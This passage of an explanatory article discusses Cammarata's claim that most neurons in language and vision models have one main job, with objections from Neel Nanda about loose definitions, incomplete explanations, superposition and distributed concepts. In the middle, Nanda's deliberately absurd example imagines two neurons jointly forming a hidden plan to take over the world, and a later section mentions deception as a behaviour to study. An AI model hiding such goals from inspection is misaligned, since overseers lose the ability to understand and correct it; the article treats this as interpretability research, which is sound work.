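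The 90% result used a larger and newer model than the 70% result, but it also counted poles, which are smaller units than neurons. Suppose a neuron has a large positive activation on French legal texts and a large negative one on reports of baseball games. Each pole has one job, although the neuron as a whole has two unrelated ones. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons could still have a different job at each pole. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting poles instead of neurons.

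The percentages also need a baseline from something other than single neurons. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT experiment, annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for "neurons". A careful audit of hidden neurons may well do better than that, but repeating it on random mixtures of Qwen3-32B's neurons would show how much of the 90% is due to the neurons themselves. The test would be fairest if the auditors didn't know which were single neurons and which were mixtures.

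### Objections to "one main job"

Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, but interpretability researchers were more reserved. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

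Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Nobody disputes that a neuron can respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata counts them as one meaning with an offshoot, while a stricter researcher would count two. The choice matters when someone uses the description to predict what the neuron will respond to. A person who knows only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", even if the link is obvious afterwards.

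Offshoots and weak activations can also make up a large part of a neuron's contribution. Suppose a neuron activates at 5 on one token in a thousand, always for the same reason, and at 0.3 on one token in ten, for a variety of reasons. Its average contribution per token is 0.005 from the strong activations and 0.03 from the weak ones. A description of its main function would cover all the strong activations but only a seventh of the total contribution. The weak activations may cancel out or have little effect on the answer, but a researcher would have to check this by ablation.

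Nanda also worries that explanations of this kind are incomplete. It may be possible to make sense of part of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a representation of socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately absurd, but the mechanism is simple. Let p and s be 1 when the two neurons are active and 0 when they are not, and let a later neuron calculate

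ReLU(p + s − 1.5).

The result is 0.5 when both neurons are active and 0 otherwise. The descriptions "pointed objects" and "socks" can both be correct, but neither shows what the two neurons do together. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for a researcher to check each one.

Head Topics reports a related objection, that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons connect to form circuits. This would be easier if each neuron had a single meaning, because each weight would then represent one connection between meanings instead of many. The weights also show which combinations a later neuron responds to, so a researcher does not need to test all 47 billion pairs separately.

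Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. He compares it to a crossword, in which every answer limits the possible answers around it. He also thinks larger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. His most optimistic view, which he calls highly speculative, is that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

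### Clear neurons and distributed concepts

If 4e:55 detects V shapes rather than cats, it still has a single meaning, but InceptionV1 would have to recognise a cat by combining the V shape with other properties, such as fur and whiskers. Hinton and colleagues described this kind of distributed representation in 1986. Cammarata's reading therefore makes the neuron easier to understand, but implies that the concept of a cat is spread over more of the network.

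Neurons that each have one clear meaning can also represent more things than there are neurons. Three neurons, one each for pointed shapes, fur and wheels, can distinguish up to eight combinations without any of them being polysemantic. A search for a cat neuron would fail in such a network, and a researcher who expected each neuron to match a noun might wrongly conclude that the network mixes concepts at random. Both sides in the dispute could then be right, because each neuron has a meaning but most familiar concepts are patterns over several neurons.

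Superposition can occur even if most hidden neurons have one main job. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they found that the models represent every token in the vocabulary and that the tokens' directions overlap. The strength of the overlap is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

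Some overlap is unavoidable in the output layer, because vectors with 4,000 entries can point in at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, while a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. The result does not contradict Cammarata's audits, since it concerns the output layer and not the hidden feed-forward neurons. But it weakens his broader claim that networks learn almost entirely by generalising and seldom, if ever, by packing unrelated things into the same space. The overlap between tokens suggests that packing is common at least in the output layer.

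### Broad abilities made of narrow neurons

If larger models have narrower neurons, a broad subject such as emotion or physics will involve more of them, which would also make groups more important for any broad ability. One neuron Cammarata describes tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out to work better than an expensive alternative. No single neuron this specific could handle emotion in general. Cammarata treats "deception" as a useful first description, but expects the behaviour to involve many smaller parts whose structure matters for safety.

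Cammarata says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found. This is relevant to whether there is a module for emotional content, but many such neurons don't by themselves make a module. The bargain neuron might mainly help predict product reviews, and a neuron for embarrassment might mainly help predict dialogue. They would then belong to different circuits, much as neurons for numbers could be active on recipes, tax forms and football results without forming an arithmetic module.

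Nanda's objection is a reason to study combinations of any neurons, including those that extend beyond a supposed module for emotions, physics or literature. His example combines socks and pointed objects, which belong to no common subject, so his objection does not support the idea of such modules either.

Cammarata's suggestion that neurons often open or close a region of the network comes closer to the idea of a functional module. If some neurons switch a region on for stories and off for tax forms, that region may be a functional module. To test this, a researcher could hold one of these neurons at the value it usually takes on tax forms while the model writes a story. If the region is used for storytelling, the story should get worse, but the model's arithmetic and its answers about falling objects should stay the same. A second neuron whose manipulation harmed arithmetic but not stories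 would complete the double dissociation.
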